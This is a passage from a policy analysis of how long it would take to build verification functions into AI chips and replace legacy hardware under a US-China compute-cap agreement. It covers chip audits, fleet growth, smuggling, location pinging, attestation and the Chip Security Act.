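Adding Caliptra's two years of block design to OpenTitan's 20 months from logic freeze to production gives about three years and eight months. This is a crude estimate because it combines two different projects, but it falls near the top of the published range of one to four years. One year seems possible only if the function already exists as a finished block and is added just before the chip's design freezes.

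### Proving that the chip matches its design

A company can sell a chip once it works, but A and B also need proof that the chip matches the design they agreed on. B could publish a flawless design for a security block and then manufacture chips in which the block is present but connected to nothing important.

Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could rule this out. The designer would disclose the relevant parts of the design. Inspectors would take a random sample of finished chips, strip them layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope to check that it matches the disclosed layout. They would then reconstruct the circuit from the layout, compare it with the disclosed logic and search that logic for backdoors. Chip companies already use the stripping, scanning and reconstruction to investigate failures and gather evidence for patent disputes. But Baker and colleagues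 list matching a scanned chip to its design code as an open research problem, and they found that such problems were getting little or no work in early 2025.

Inspectors could instead re-run the software that turned the code into a layout and compare the results. But that software doesn't always produce the same layout twice, and running it on a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

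Inspectors can work faster by destroying more chips. For example, they could strip 100 chips to 100 different depths and scan them all at once, but each chip would then reveal only one layer. If B had altered one layer in 1 percent of its chips, inspectors would need about 300 chips for each layer to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. For 100 layers that is 30,000 chips, worth $900 million at $30,000 each. Stripping 300 chips completely would give the same chance using $9 million worth of chips, but would take longer. With either method, inspectors could reduce the work by scanning only the security block and its connections. They would also have less work if B had altered the masks, the stencils that print the circuits, because every chip made with those masks would carry the alteration and a handful of samples would be enough.

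The embedded off-switch has blocks all over the chip, which makes it difficult to defeat but also difficult to audit, because inspectors would have to examine most of the layout to confirm that no path avoids them. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the verification functions in dedicated blocks whose designs can be open to outside auditors. An attacker would have fewer places to disable, but inspectors could finish much sooner. Dedicated blocks seem the better choice for an agreement that relies on inspection and tamper-evident hardware.

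Chips designed and made in China would be the hardest for an American inspector to verify, because the United States would trust neither the designer nor the factory. Research on hardware security more often assumes an honest designer and a dishonest factory. If the designer is dishonest, confirming that a chip matches its design proves little, because the design itself may contain a backdoor. The designer also normally holds the keys that sign firmware updates, so the parties would have to revoke those keys and create new ones under joint control. The designer could also understate the chip's speed, so that a run over the cap would be logged as under it. Baker and colleagues propose testing new chips against known ones, or using scans to work out how many operations the circuits can perform per clock cycle.

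China would have the same doubts about Nvidia's chips. With a common open block, the two sides would not have to audit two different security designs, but they would still have to check how the block connects to each new chip. Every designer would also need its own tape-out, and the agreement could not rely on the new hardware until the slowest designer had finished.

Nobody has done such an audit of AI chips between rival states, so its duration is a guess. Much of it could overlap with other stages. Each side could review the other's logic before tape-out and scan the first chips while engineers tested others from the same wafers. Inspectors could instead watch the manufacturing, which would destroy fewer chips but require B to admit foreigners to some of its most sensitive factories.

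### What AI can shorten

Formal verification has been slow because it takes a lot of expert labor and is hard to apply to complex hardware. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI might reduce the cost. That now looks likely, since AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs. Small security blocks are the natural place to start, and outside firms already do formal verification on Caliptra's releases. AI could also write logic and test cases, look for weaknesses before tape-out and help reconstruct circuits from microscope images. A proof would still cover only the properties that engineers thought to state, and it would apply to the logic rather than the physical chip, which an attacker can disturb with a laser or a sudden change in voltage.

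OpenTitan's design and checking, from the announcement to tape-out, took 48 of the project's 76 months. If AI had made that part ten times as fast, the project would still have taken about 33 months, because the remaining steps took 28.

Factory processes determine only part of that remaining time. Fabricating and packaging an AI chip takes months, and neither better designers nor more staff would speed that up. But most of OpenTitan's 28 months went to testing, preparing for production and getting the chip into a product. Governments could shorten those steps with money and priority at the factory, and AI could help by finding faults early enough to avoid a redesign.

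An optimistic schedule for an AI chip might allow five months for AI-assisted design and checking, four for wafers and packaging, six for testing and three for ramp-up. That makes a year and a half, assuming the first chips work, the auditors raise no objection and the verification function doesn't have to wait for the next architecture freeze. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the schedule could slip by months, and missing a freeze could add a year.

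A and B could do much of the early work before they have an agreement. O'Gara and colleagues argue that, with lead times this long, research on hardware mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive". If both sides had already designed a common block, tested it against attacks and audited it, they could have it ready for the next chip whose logic was about to be frozen. If that chip followed OpenTitan's timeline, production would begin about 20 months after the freeze.

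## How fast new chips replace old ones in data centers

The first chips with a verification function will join tens of millions that lack it. Owners buy chips much faster than they retire them, so how soon the new chips outweigh the old depends mostly on how fast sales are growing.

### Sales and stock

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents because chips differ in speed. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so one Google TPU v7 chip counts as about 2.3. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Their combined computing power also happens to be about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to an Epoch total cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

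In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is statistically weak, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had just begun shipping its Rubin chips and had recorded no revenue from them by July 2026.

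The total stock grew at a similar rate, 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026. If that rate holds throughout 2026, the stock will have grown from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to about 50 million by the end of 2026.

Nvidia's chips supply about two thirds of the total. Google's are catching up. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. A verification function that only Nvidia adopted would therefore miss a large part of the fleet.

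### The legacy share

Suppose that from some date, the changeover, every new chip has the function, and that nobody retires an old one. The computing power of the legacy chips then stays constant while the total keeps growing. If the total doubles every T months, it is 2^(t/T) times as large after t months, so the legacy share is

2^(−t/T).

With T = 9, the total grows tenfold in about 30 months, which cuts the legacy share to 10 percent, and a hundredfold in about 60 months, which cuts it to 1 percent. With T = 18, these times double to about five and ten years.

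| Months after the changeover | Legacy share, stock doubles every 9 months | Legacy share, stock doubles every 18 months | Legacy share, sales stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 63% | 52% |
| 24 | 16% | 40% | 35% |
| 36 | 6% | 25% | 27% |
| 48 | 2.5% | 16% | 21% |
| 60 | 1% | 10% | 18% |

In the last column, the stock doubles every nine months until the changeover, and sales then stay constant. The share of legacy chips would take almost ten years to fall to 10 percent. An agreement could itself stop sales from growing. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include caps on chip production, which would limit the world's total computing power but keep legacy chips a large part of it for much longer.

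The formula uses the growth rate of the stock, while Epoch's nine-month doubling time is for sales. The two rates are equal only after sales have grown steadily for a long time. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the stock tripled while newly installed computing power grew 2.7 times. If a stock of 1 triples in a year, it gains 2. If additions then grow 2.5 times a year, the next year adds 5, and the stock grows from 3 to 8, or about 2.7 times. The year after that adds 12.5, and the stock grows about 2.6 times. The difference is already small, so nine months is a fair value for T today, though a sudden boom or slump in sales would make the two rates diverge again.

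Another assumption is that sales of old models stop at the changeover, but in practice they fade over about a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up 59 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2024, when sales of its successor, Blackwell, began, and 23, 13 and 5 percent in the next three quarters. If the switch to chips with verification followed the same pattern, these late sales would make the legacy fleet about 30 percent larger and delay every entry in the nine-month column by about three and a half months.

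The slowest designer to adopt the function matters more than this delay. If a company with a constant 5 percent of sales never adopts it, the legacy share will never fall below 5 percent, however long A and B wait.

The formula fits Nvidia's history well. In the second quarter of 2020, as the Ampere generation arrived, older chips made up 96 percent of Nvidia's installed computing power, according to Epoch AI. Their share fell to 51 percent a year later, then to 20, 9 and 3 percent in the following three years. Epoch found that total installed computing power grew by a factor of 2.3 each year, and at that rate the formula gives 42, 18, 8 and 3 percent. The results match partly because the growth rate comes from the same data. Epoch also inferred the mix of generations from clusters that account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales. Still, late sales of older chips and chip failures evidently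 had little effect on the pattern.

### Rechecking the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne's estimate allows 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches for older chips to drop out of frontier development. They cite Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips, but both figures match medians from a different Epoch analysis of how long chip designs stay in use at the frontier. For each design, Epoch measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. The median was 2.7 years for all designs and 3.9 years for the five finished designs from Nvidia's V100 onward, which ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

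If Petrie and Aarne did take their range from those medians, they mistakenly counted from the release of the new chip, whereas Epoch counted from the release of the old one. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and its successor, the B200, in 2024. With a two-year gap like that, a chip that stays at the frontier for 3.9 years has 1.9 years left when its successor appears. Displacement would then take 0.7 to 1.9 years, and adding 1 to 4 years for design would bring the total to 1.7 to 5.9 years.

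However, that shorter estimate is of limited use to A and B. Developers stop using a chip for frontier training because they can buy a better one, but the old chip still works, and a state could secretly train on it to break the cap.

Legacy chips' share of the total is a better guide. At the growth rate of 2.3 times a year in the data Petrie and Aarne cite, it would fall to about 11 percent after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years. At the newer rate of 2.5 times a year, it would reach those levels after about 2.5 and 3.5 years. Adding the design time gives 3.5 to 7.5 years, so the latest data shorten the original estimate by only a few months.

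A slowdown in growth would change the estimate far more. If the stock of chips doubled every 18 months, the same levels would take 4.9 and 7 years to reach, and the total would be about 6 to 11 years. Petrie and Aarne think it is unclear whether exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI chips would begin to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity. A major design change that Nvidia began now would reach customers around the end of 2029 and spread mostly in the years when growth is hardest to predict.

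### A small share of a very large fleet

In the formula, all the old chips remain, so the legacy share falls only because the total grows. If the changeover came at the end of 2026, the legacy fleet would be about 50 million H100-equivalents. Five years later it would be the same size but only 1 percent of the total. That is enough for 5,000 clusters of 10,000 chips, each able to break A and B's cap in a month.

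A later changeover leaves more chips without the function. If the stock kept doubling every nine months until the end of 2029, it would reach about 800 million H100-equivalents, none of which would have it. At this rate, each nine months that A and B wait for a better design doubles the stock of chips they have to deal with by other means, such as retrofitting them or collecting them under inspection.

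How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If A mainly fears that B will secretly outpace the AI development both sides do openly, the share is a reasonable measure, because B is unlikely to get ahead with 1 percent of the world's computing power against the other 99. If A fears that any training run above a fixed size could produce a catastrophic model, only the absolute amount of computing power matters.

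Old chips eventually wear out. Epoch found estimates of a GPU's average working life ranging from 3 to more than 9 years. The low estimate comes from a six-year study of a cluster of 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, in which each GPU averaged 2.9 years between failures. The high estimate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1, during which 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or one failure per GPU about every nine years. Many such failures don't destroy the chip, so both estimates are lower bounds on how long the hardware lasts.

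In its model of the chip stock, Epoch assumed that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of a year and a half. If so, a legacy fleet of 50 million H100-equivalents would shrink to about 14 million five years after the changeover. After eight years, less than 1 percent would still work, but that would be about 400,000 H100-equivalents, forty times as many as the violation in the example requires.

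Owners may retire chips that still work. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites Nvidia's B100, which reportedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A company that can't get more electricity may therefore get more computing done by replacing its A100s with B100s. The operators of the Titan supercomputer shut it down in favor of its successor, Summit, for much the same reason.

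How quickly data centers replace AI chips is disputed. Experts told CNN that the chips are good for training large language models for 18 months to three years, and for lighter work for several more (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). According to AFP (2025), cloud companies before the AI boom typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years. Critics now think such assumptions are too optimistic. Long contracts keep some chips in service. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under such contracts, so the chips it uses stay in its fleet for several years.

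Early retirement helps A and B only if somebody destroys the chips or keeps track of them. A cloud company that replaces its H100s can sell them, and Epoch thinks second-hand chips probably reappear in its data as parts of new clusters. A chip is easier to monitor in a large, declared data center than after a dealer has resold it. A wave of early retirements could therefore make verification harder, even as it improved the figures for the declared fleet.

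### China's separate fleet

If the agreement is between the United States and China, a single replacement schedule will not describe both countries' chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The estimate is about 14 percent of the world total and includes computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centers abroad.

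Chinese companies owned AI chips equivalent to about 244,000 H100s at the start of 2024 and 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch figures in Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News*. These figures leave out smuggled and rented chips. They imply that the stock doubled about every eleven months. At that rate, if every new chip in China had the verification function, chips without it would fall to 10 percent of the stock in about three years and 1 percent in about six.

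The changeover to chips with the verification function would probably come later in China. Huawei designs its Ascend chips and has them made through a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei sold the equivalent of about 180,000 H100s in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. According to Epoch, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, so a function in Nvidia's chips would cover a shrinking share of the chips China buys. If Huawei adopted the function two years after Nvidia, China's legacy share would fall to 10 percent about five years after Nvidia's changeover.

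Chinese owners also have more reason than American ones to keep old hardware, because they may not be allowed to buy the latest chips to replace it. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s, a slower chip for the Chinese market, between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Chinese companies will probably run these chips until they break.

China also has smuggled chips that neither government has recorded. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. One smuggling route appears to run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports. If an agreement began with each side declaring its chips, China would have to be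 persuaded to declare the smuggled ones too, and the companies that hold them have spent years hiding them from the United States.

### Chips with no known owner

Smuggled chips are among the 4.5 million that Epoch AI could not trace to an owning company. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of these to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and Epoch has no definitive breakdown of this group, according to its *FAQ*.

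Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and small errors matter when estimating how many are not. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch found in April 2026 that it had not subtracted some of Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That error was about as large as the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think could be missing.

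Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. States would know more, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors. But if about 5 percent of new computing power continued to go unrecorded, the untraced amount would grow at the same rate as the total.

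### When a violation needs fewer chips

So far the cap has stayed at 10²⁵ operations. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that A and B would have to keep lowering it, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. Faster chips add to the problem by fitting the same computing power into a smaller building, and new training methods let developers split a training run across several sites.

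Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which don't need the cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that reveal a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below.

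Electricity records are less useful for finding small data centers than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. The estimate for sites drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is 10,000 to 30,000, and a 0.1-megawatt load also looks like those of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

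As an illustration, suppose the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year and the cap falls with it. A violation that initially takes 10,000 chips running for a month would take about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. If the total stock of chips doubles every nine months, the legacy share would fall to 2.5 percent over those four years. But a legacy fleet of 50 million H100-equivalents, initially enough for 5,000 clusters of the size needed for a violation, would then be enough for about 400,000, each of which would fit in one or two shipping containers.

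The estimate that detection fails below 10,000 chips rests on a single study of public satellite images, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and informants could reveal a cluster that satellites would miss. Still, there is little doubt that clusters become harder to find as the cap falls, which favors tracking chips early. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known chips and following new ones from the factory would hold up much better under a lower cap, because both methods track individual chips, whatever the size of the cluster. Tracking from the factory needs no new circuits in the chip, so A and B could start it years before the changeover.

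## Firmware and software on chips already installed: location, attestation and usage logs

Firmware and software updates are the quickest way for A and B to get any verification from legacy chips, but the time needed depends on the function. Software that estimates a chip's rough location already covers more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia's recent chips can sign statements about their identity and firmware. A usage log that could show whether a large cluster had kept to a training cap is much further off.

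### How delay limits distance

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a location check, a server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200t km, half of it on the way out. The distance d between server and chip therefore satisfies

d ≤ 100t km.

A 10-millisecond round trip over fiber puts the chip within 1,000 km. Radio signals travel faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier that wants a limit no opponent could beat should allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, which gives 1,500 km.

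The true distance is usually well below the limit, because cables take detours and the network equipment and the chip need time to process the message. If processing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, a chip on a fiber connection would be within 600 km. But the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it knows that the chip could not have answered faster. Delaying a reply can only make a chip look farther away, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply could come from a chip at any distance up to the limit.

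The servers are called landmarks. The time each reply takes limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. For some purposes one landmark is enough. Suppose a chip exported to Singapore answers a landmark there in 10 milliseconds. The island of Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is almost 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be in Hainan or on the mainland, however fast its owner's connection is.

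The closer a landmark is to the country being ruled out, the faster the chip must reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses Japan and China as a case study. Fukuoka, in western Japan, is about 800 km from the nearest Chinese coast, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China.

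### Location checks on real chips

Google was tracking the location of its own AI chips across its data centers in 2025, according to Reuters, which cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations. Google owns the chips and the buildings, so this is evidence that tracking works at scale when the owner wants it to.

Developers have also demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, also cites H100 prototypes. The basic check evidently needs no new circuits, since Nvidia designed the H100 years before anyone proposed such a law.

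The best accuracy to expect is about 20 miles (32 km), according to an estimate that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) attributes to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By the delay bound, 32 km corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be close by, and the network and the chip could add almost no delay. Even then, a circle with a 32 km radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers, twice the area of Greater London.

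In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips' performance across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The software uses communication delays and telemetry, the routine measurements that servers report about themselves, to assess whether chips are at authorized locations, as EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia planned to offer the location function first on Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, and was looking into offering it on older ones.

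The tool was optional for customers at first, but that changed in November 2026. Early that month, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On November 30, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which is free (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

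The product was installed on more than 100,000 GPUs less than a year after it was announced, mostly without compulsion. That is fast for a hardware-enabled mechanism, but those GPUs are only about half a percent of the AI chips shipped by late 2025. Nvidia can press its customers to install the software because they want more chips and official partner status, but it has no such leverage over a company that bought smuggled chips.

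### What a location system needs besides software

The fullest assessment of such a system is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. It compares ways of locating exported chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET rated delay-based checks, which it calls ping-based location verification, above other geolocation methods, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. It found only physical inspections comparably feasible, and recommends a small number of them to follow up suspicious results.

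CSET concludes that location verification is affordable, though its cost is not trivial. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET found that ping-based checks are more cost-effective than inspections and that this advantage grows as more chips go into service. This is as expected, since an extra ping costs almost nothing while an extra inspection requires someone to travel to the site.

Most of the remaining work is organizational. Somebody has to run the landmarks and the servers that collect results, and somebody has to keep a record of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. CSET would assign the record-keeping to a single body, which could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the US export-control agency), the chip designers or a trusted third party. It would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also advises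 letting companies choose their own methods at first and considering a uniform mandate only after a testing period. This would make the first year easier but delay a single system covering all exported chips.

BIS may be the bottleneck. As of July 2026, a small budget and outdated technology were hampering its existing checks, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the bureau's resources extremely constrained. More data would not help much without people to act on it. If a system tracked a million chips and one in a thousand failed to respond each week, nearly always because of repairs or network faults, investigators would have a thousand cases a week to sort through.

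For export control, CSET supports location verification as a source of leads and a way to raise smugglers' costs, but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. A and B would face a further problem, because neither would accept landmarks certified only by the other's trade ministry.

### What current chips can sign

Attestation is also available today, through confidential computing on Nvidia's chips from the H100 onward. Nvidia gives each GPU a private key at manufacture. When a verifier sends a random number, the GPU computes short fingerprints of its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result with its private key. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia, compares the fingerprints with published reference values and learns whether the GPU is in confidential mode. The random number prevents the owner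 from replaying an old answer.

The server's main processor, usually from AMD or Intel, can sign a similar statement about the software environment it has started. From the two statements together, A learns that a particular GPU, with known firmware, was attached to a machine that started a known software image. A does not learn what that software then computed. If the image can run any program the owner chooses, A has learned very little about B's work.

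Cloud customers already use attestation on Nvidia's H100, which Microsoft has rented out in confidential mode since 2024. A government that wanted signed inventories of recent Nvidia chips could therefore start from a commercial product. The remaining work would be to connect it to each data center and agree on who receives the reports. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, has no comparable function in general use. Chips from other designers would need their own schemes.

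Jobs that use many chips are harder to verify. The H100's confidential mode began with single GPUs. Nvidia later added a mode that covers the eight GPUs in one server but leaves the links between them unencrypted. Blackwell can encrypt those links. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but that system was only beginning to ship in the second half of the year. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 of these racks. Each rack could produce its own attestation, but software would still have to protect the traffic between racks and record which racks had worked together.

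No one has shown that any protection on installed chips can withstand a determined state that owns the hardware, so A and B should treat signed statements as evidence to check by other means.

### From signed statements to a usage log

A and B could try to build a usage log from these parts. They would jointly write a logging program, and B would run it inside the confidential environment alongside its AI software. Attestation would confirm that the agreed program had started. At the start and end of each job, the program would record the time, the number of operations and a fingerprint of the model, and sign the record. A would learn how much B had computed without seeing B's data or models.

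Such a log could be enough to show that a small site can't break the cap. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so reaching a cap of 10²⁵ would take roughly 800 chips running for a year. If B's log reliably shows that a site has only 500 chips, that site alone can't break the cap within the year, whatever its chips are doing.

At a large site, the total number of operations is almost no help in checking compliance. A cluster of 100,000 chips performs enough operations in a year to reach the cap about 126 times, which is legal if it uses them to answer customers' questions. To show compliance, the log has to divide the total among jobs and establish what each job was. The division must be very accurate, because even a 1 percent error could hide a run over the cap.

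The agreement would have to define what counts as one run, because developers routinely stop training, save the model and continue later, perhaps at another site or with different data. Ten jobs of 10²⁴ operations each could be ten separate models or ten stages in training one model. The log can distinguish these cases only if it records which saved model each job began with, and if logs from different sites use the same format, so that the fingerprints can be compared. The agreement would also need a rule for models whose training began before the logs did.

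Modern training makes classification harder still. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which looks very much like answering customers on the chip. Counting only the steps that change the model would understate the size of such a run, while counting all generated text would include a lot of ordinary customer use.

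A verifier could re-run a random sample of the logged work, as earlier proposals suggest, to check whether the descriptions are accurate. But a log covers only the jobs that B runs through it. It doesn't account for the hours a chip spends outside confidential mode, even if the reason for leaving it is legitimate. Ansari considers today's performance counters a poor basis for metering, and that objection applies here too.

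The dependence on newer chips would also slow deployment. If a trustworthy log needs protection across a whole rack, it can spread only as fast as racks like Vera Rubin do. Even if every new system had the function, older chips would still supply 16 percent of computing power after two years at the current growth rate. Programmers could have a trial version ready within months, though I/O between racks and the agreed definition of a run would still need work. A log covering most of a country's computing power is probably at least two years away.

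### Licenses in firmware

Firmware could also enforce a rule instead of reporting compliance. At startup, it would check for an operating license like the one CNAS proposed, a small file that identifies the chip, gives an expiry date and is signed by the licensing authority.

Writing the code is probably easier than deploying it and running the licensing system. The authority would have to issue licenses to millions of chips without interruption, because a fault in its system could shut down compliant data centers. Owners of legacy chips would first have to install the new firmware, so the scheme would have little control over the owners who most need monitoring.

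Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill now before Congress would require much less.

### The Chip Security Act as evidence on timing

The history of the Chip Security Act gives some idea of how long governments and companies take to act when much of the technology exists.

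The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, gave the US Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported chips. By July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended this to one year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 also extended the original deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms from one year to two, and no longer required Commerce to mandate the mechanisms it approved. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, suspects that industry pressure caused the delays.

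In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) for inclusion in the annual defense bill. The dates below assume that the amendment becomes law unchanged at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
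| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of 2028 |
| Commerce may require stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

These are maximums, and Commerce could move faster. But a requirement at the end of 2027 would come 31 months after the bill was introduced, and Nvidia began shipping the required function in the meantime. Most of the first year would go to consultation and rulemaking.

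The one-year deadline is weaker evidence about software than it seems, because an exporter could satisfy the June text with periodic audits at the customer's site, or with statements from a reliable US company that all its chips are accounted for, instead of pings. The text also limits the first requirement to techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment, and it does not direct Commerce to mandate physical hardware changes for location checks or anything like a kill switch. The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers chips abroad, so a chip already in a foreign data center would fall outside it until it moved. Commerce could, however, check the location of chips exported earlier and keep a record of them.

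The Chip Security Act looked close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so its deadlines may differ from those in the table.

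Industry groups have disputed that the technology is ready. In March 2026, responding to the bill before the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" on-chip mechanisms (SIA 2026). CCIA and other industry groups asked Congress to have technical experts from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate the options before requiring any of them.

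Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster is also a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical.

His account has nonetheless been easier to believe since November 30, when Nvidia decided to require its own location software abroad. The association's objection makes most sense for new circuits or protections that would have to withstand serious attack, and is hard to sustain for country-level software checks, which Nvidia's customers already run. The two sides probably disagree less than the quotations suggest, because "feasible" means something different in each case.

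### Smuggling and rival states

Today's location checks are already useful against smuggling, because the authorities mainly want to know whether a chip has crossed a border, and an error of a few hundred kilometers often doesn't matter. The checks also don't need to catch every chip. If a cloud company in Malaysia can't account for a tenth of its GPUs, Nvidia can stop supplying it and investigators have a lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China.

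Confirming which country a chip is in helps catch smuggling, but it doesn't help A, because B's chips are supposed to be in B. A wants to know whether 10,000 chips have been moved from a declared data center to a warehouse 15 km away, and a check accurate to 32 km at best can't show that. A could ask for a landmark inside the data center, but that would mean installing and guarding a device there. B's government might also be helping the owner cheat, whereas a smuggler usually has to hide from the local authorities as well as the US government. These differences explain most of why Fleet Intelligence spread to 100,000 chips within a year, while Scher and Thiergart allow 2 to 4 years for location checks that could withstand a leading state.

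A and B could soon have an inventory of each other's recent chips. Each side's chips would sign their identities, and the other side would keep the list. An inspector who later visited a site could compare the chips in the racks with those on the list, and a chip that turned up at two sites would be easy to spot. If thousands of chips stopped responding, A would have grounds to request a visit. Rehman argues that Commerce's record of exported chips should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. The June text exempts chips in the United States, so the record would omit them and a reciprocal agreement would also need a domestic register.

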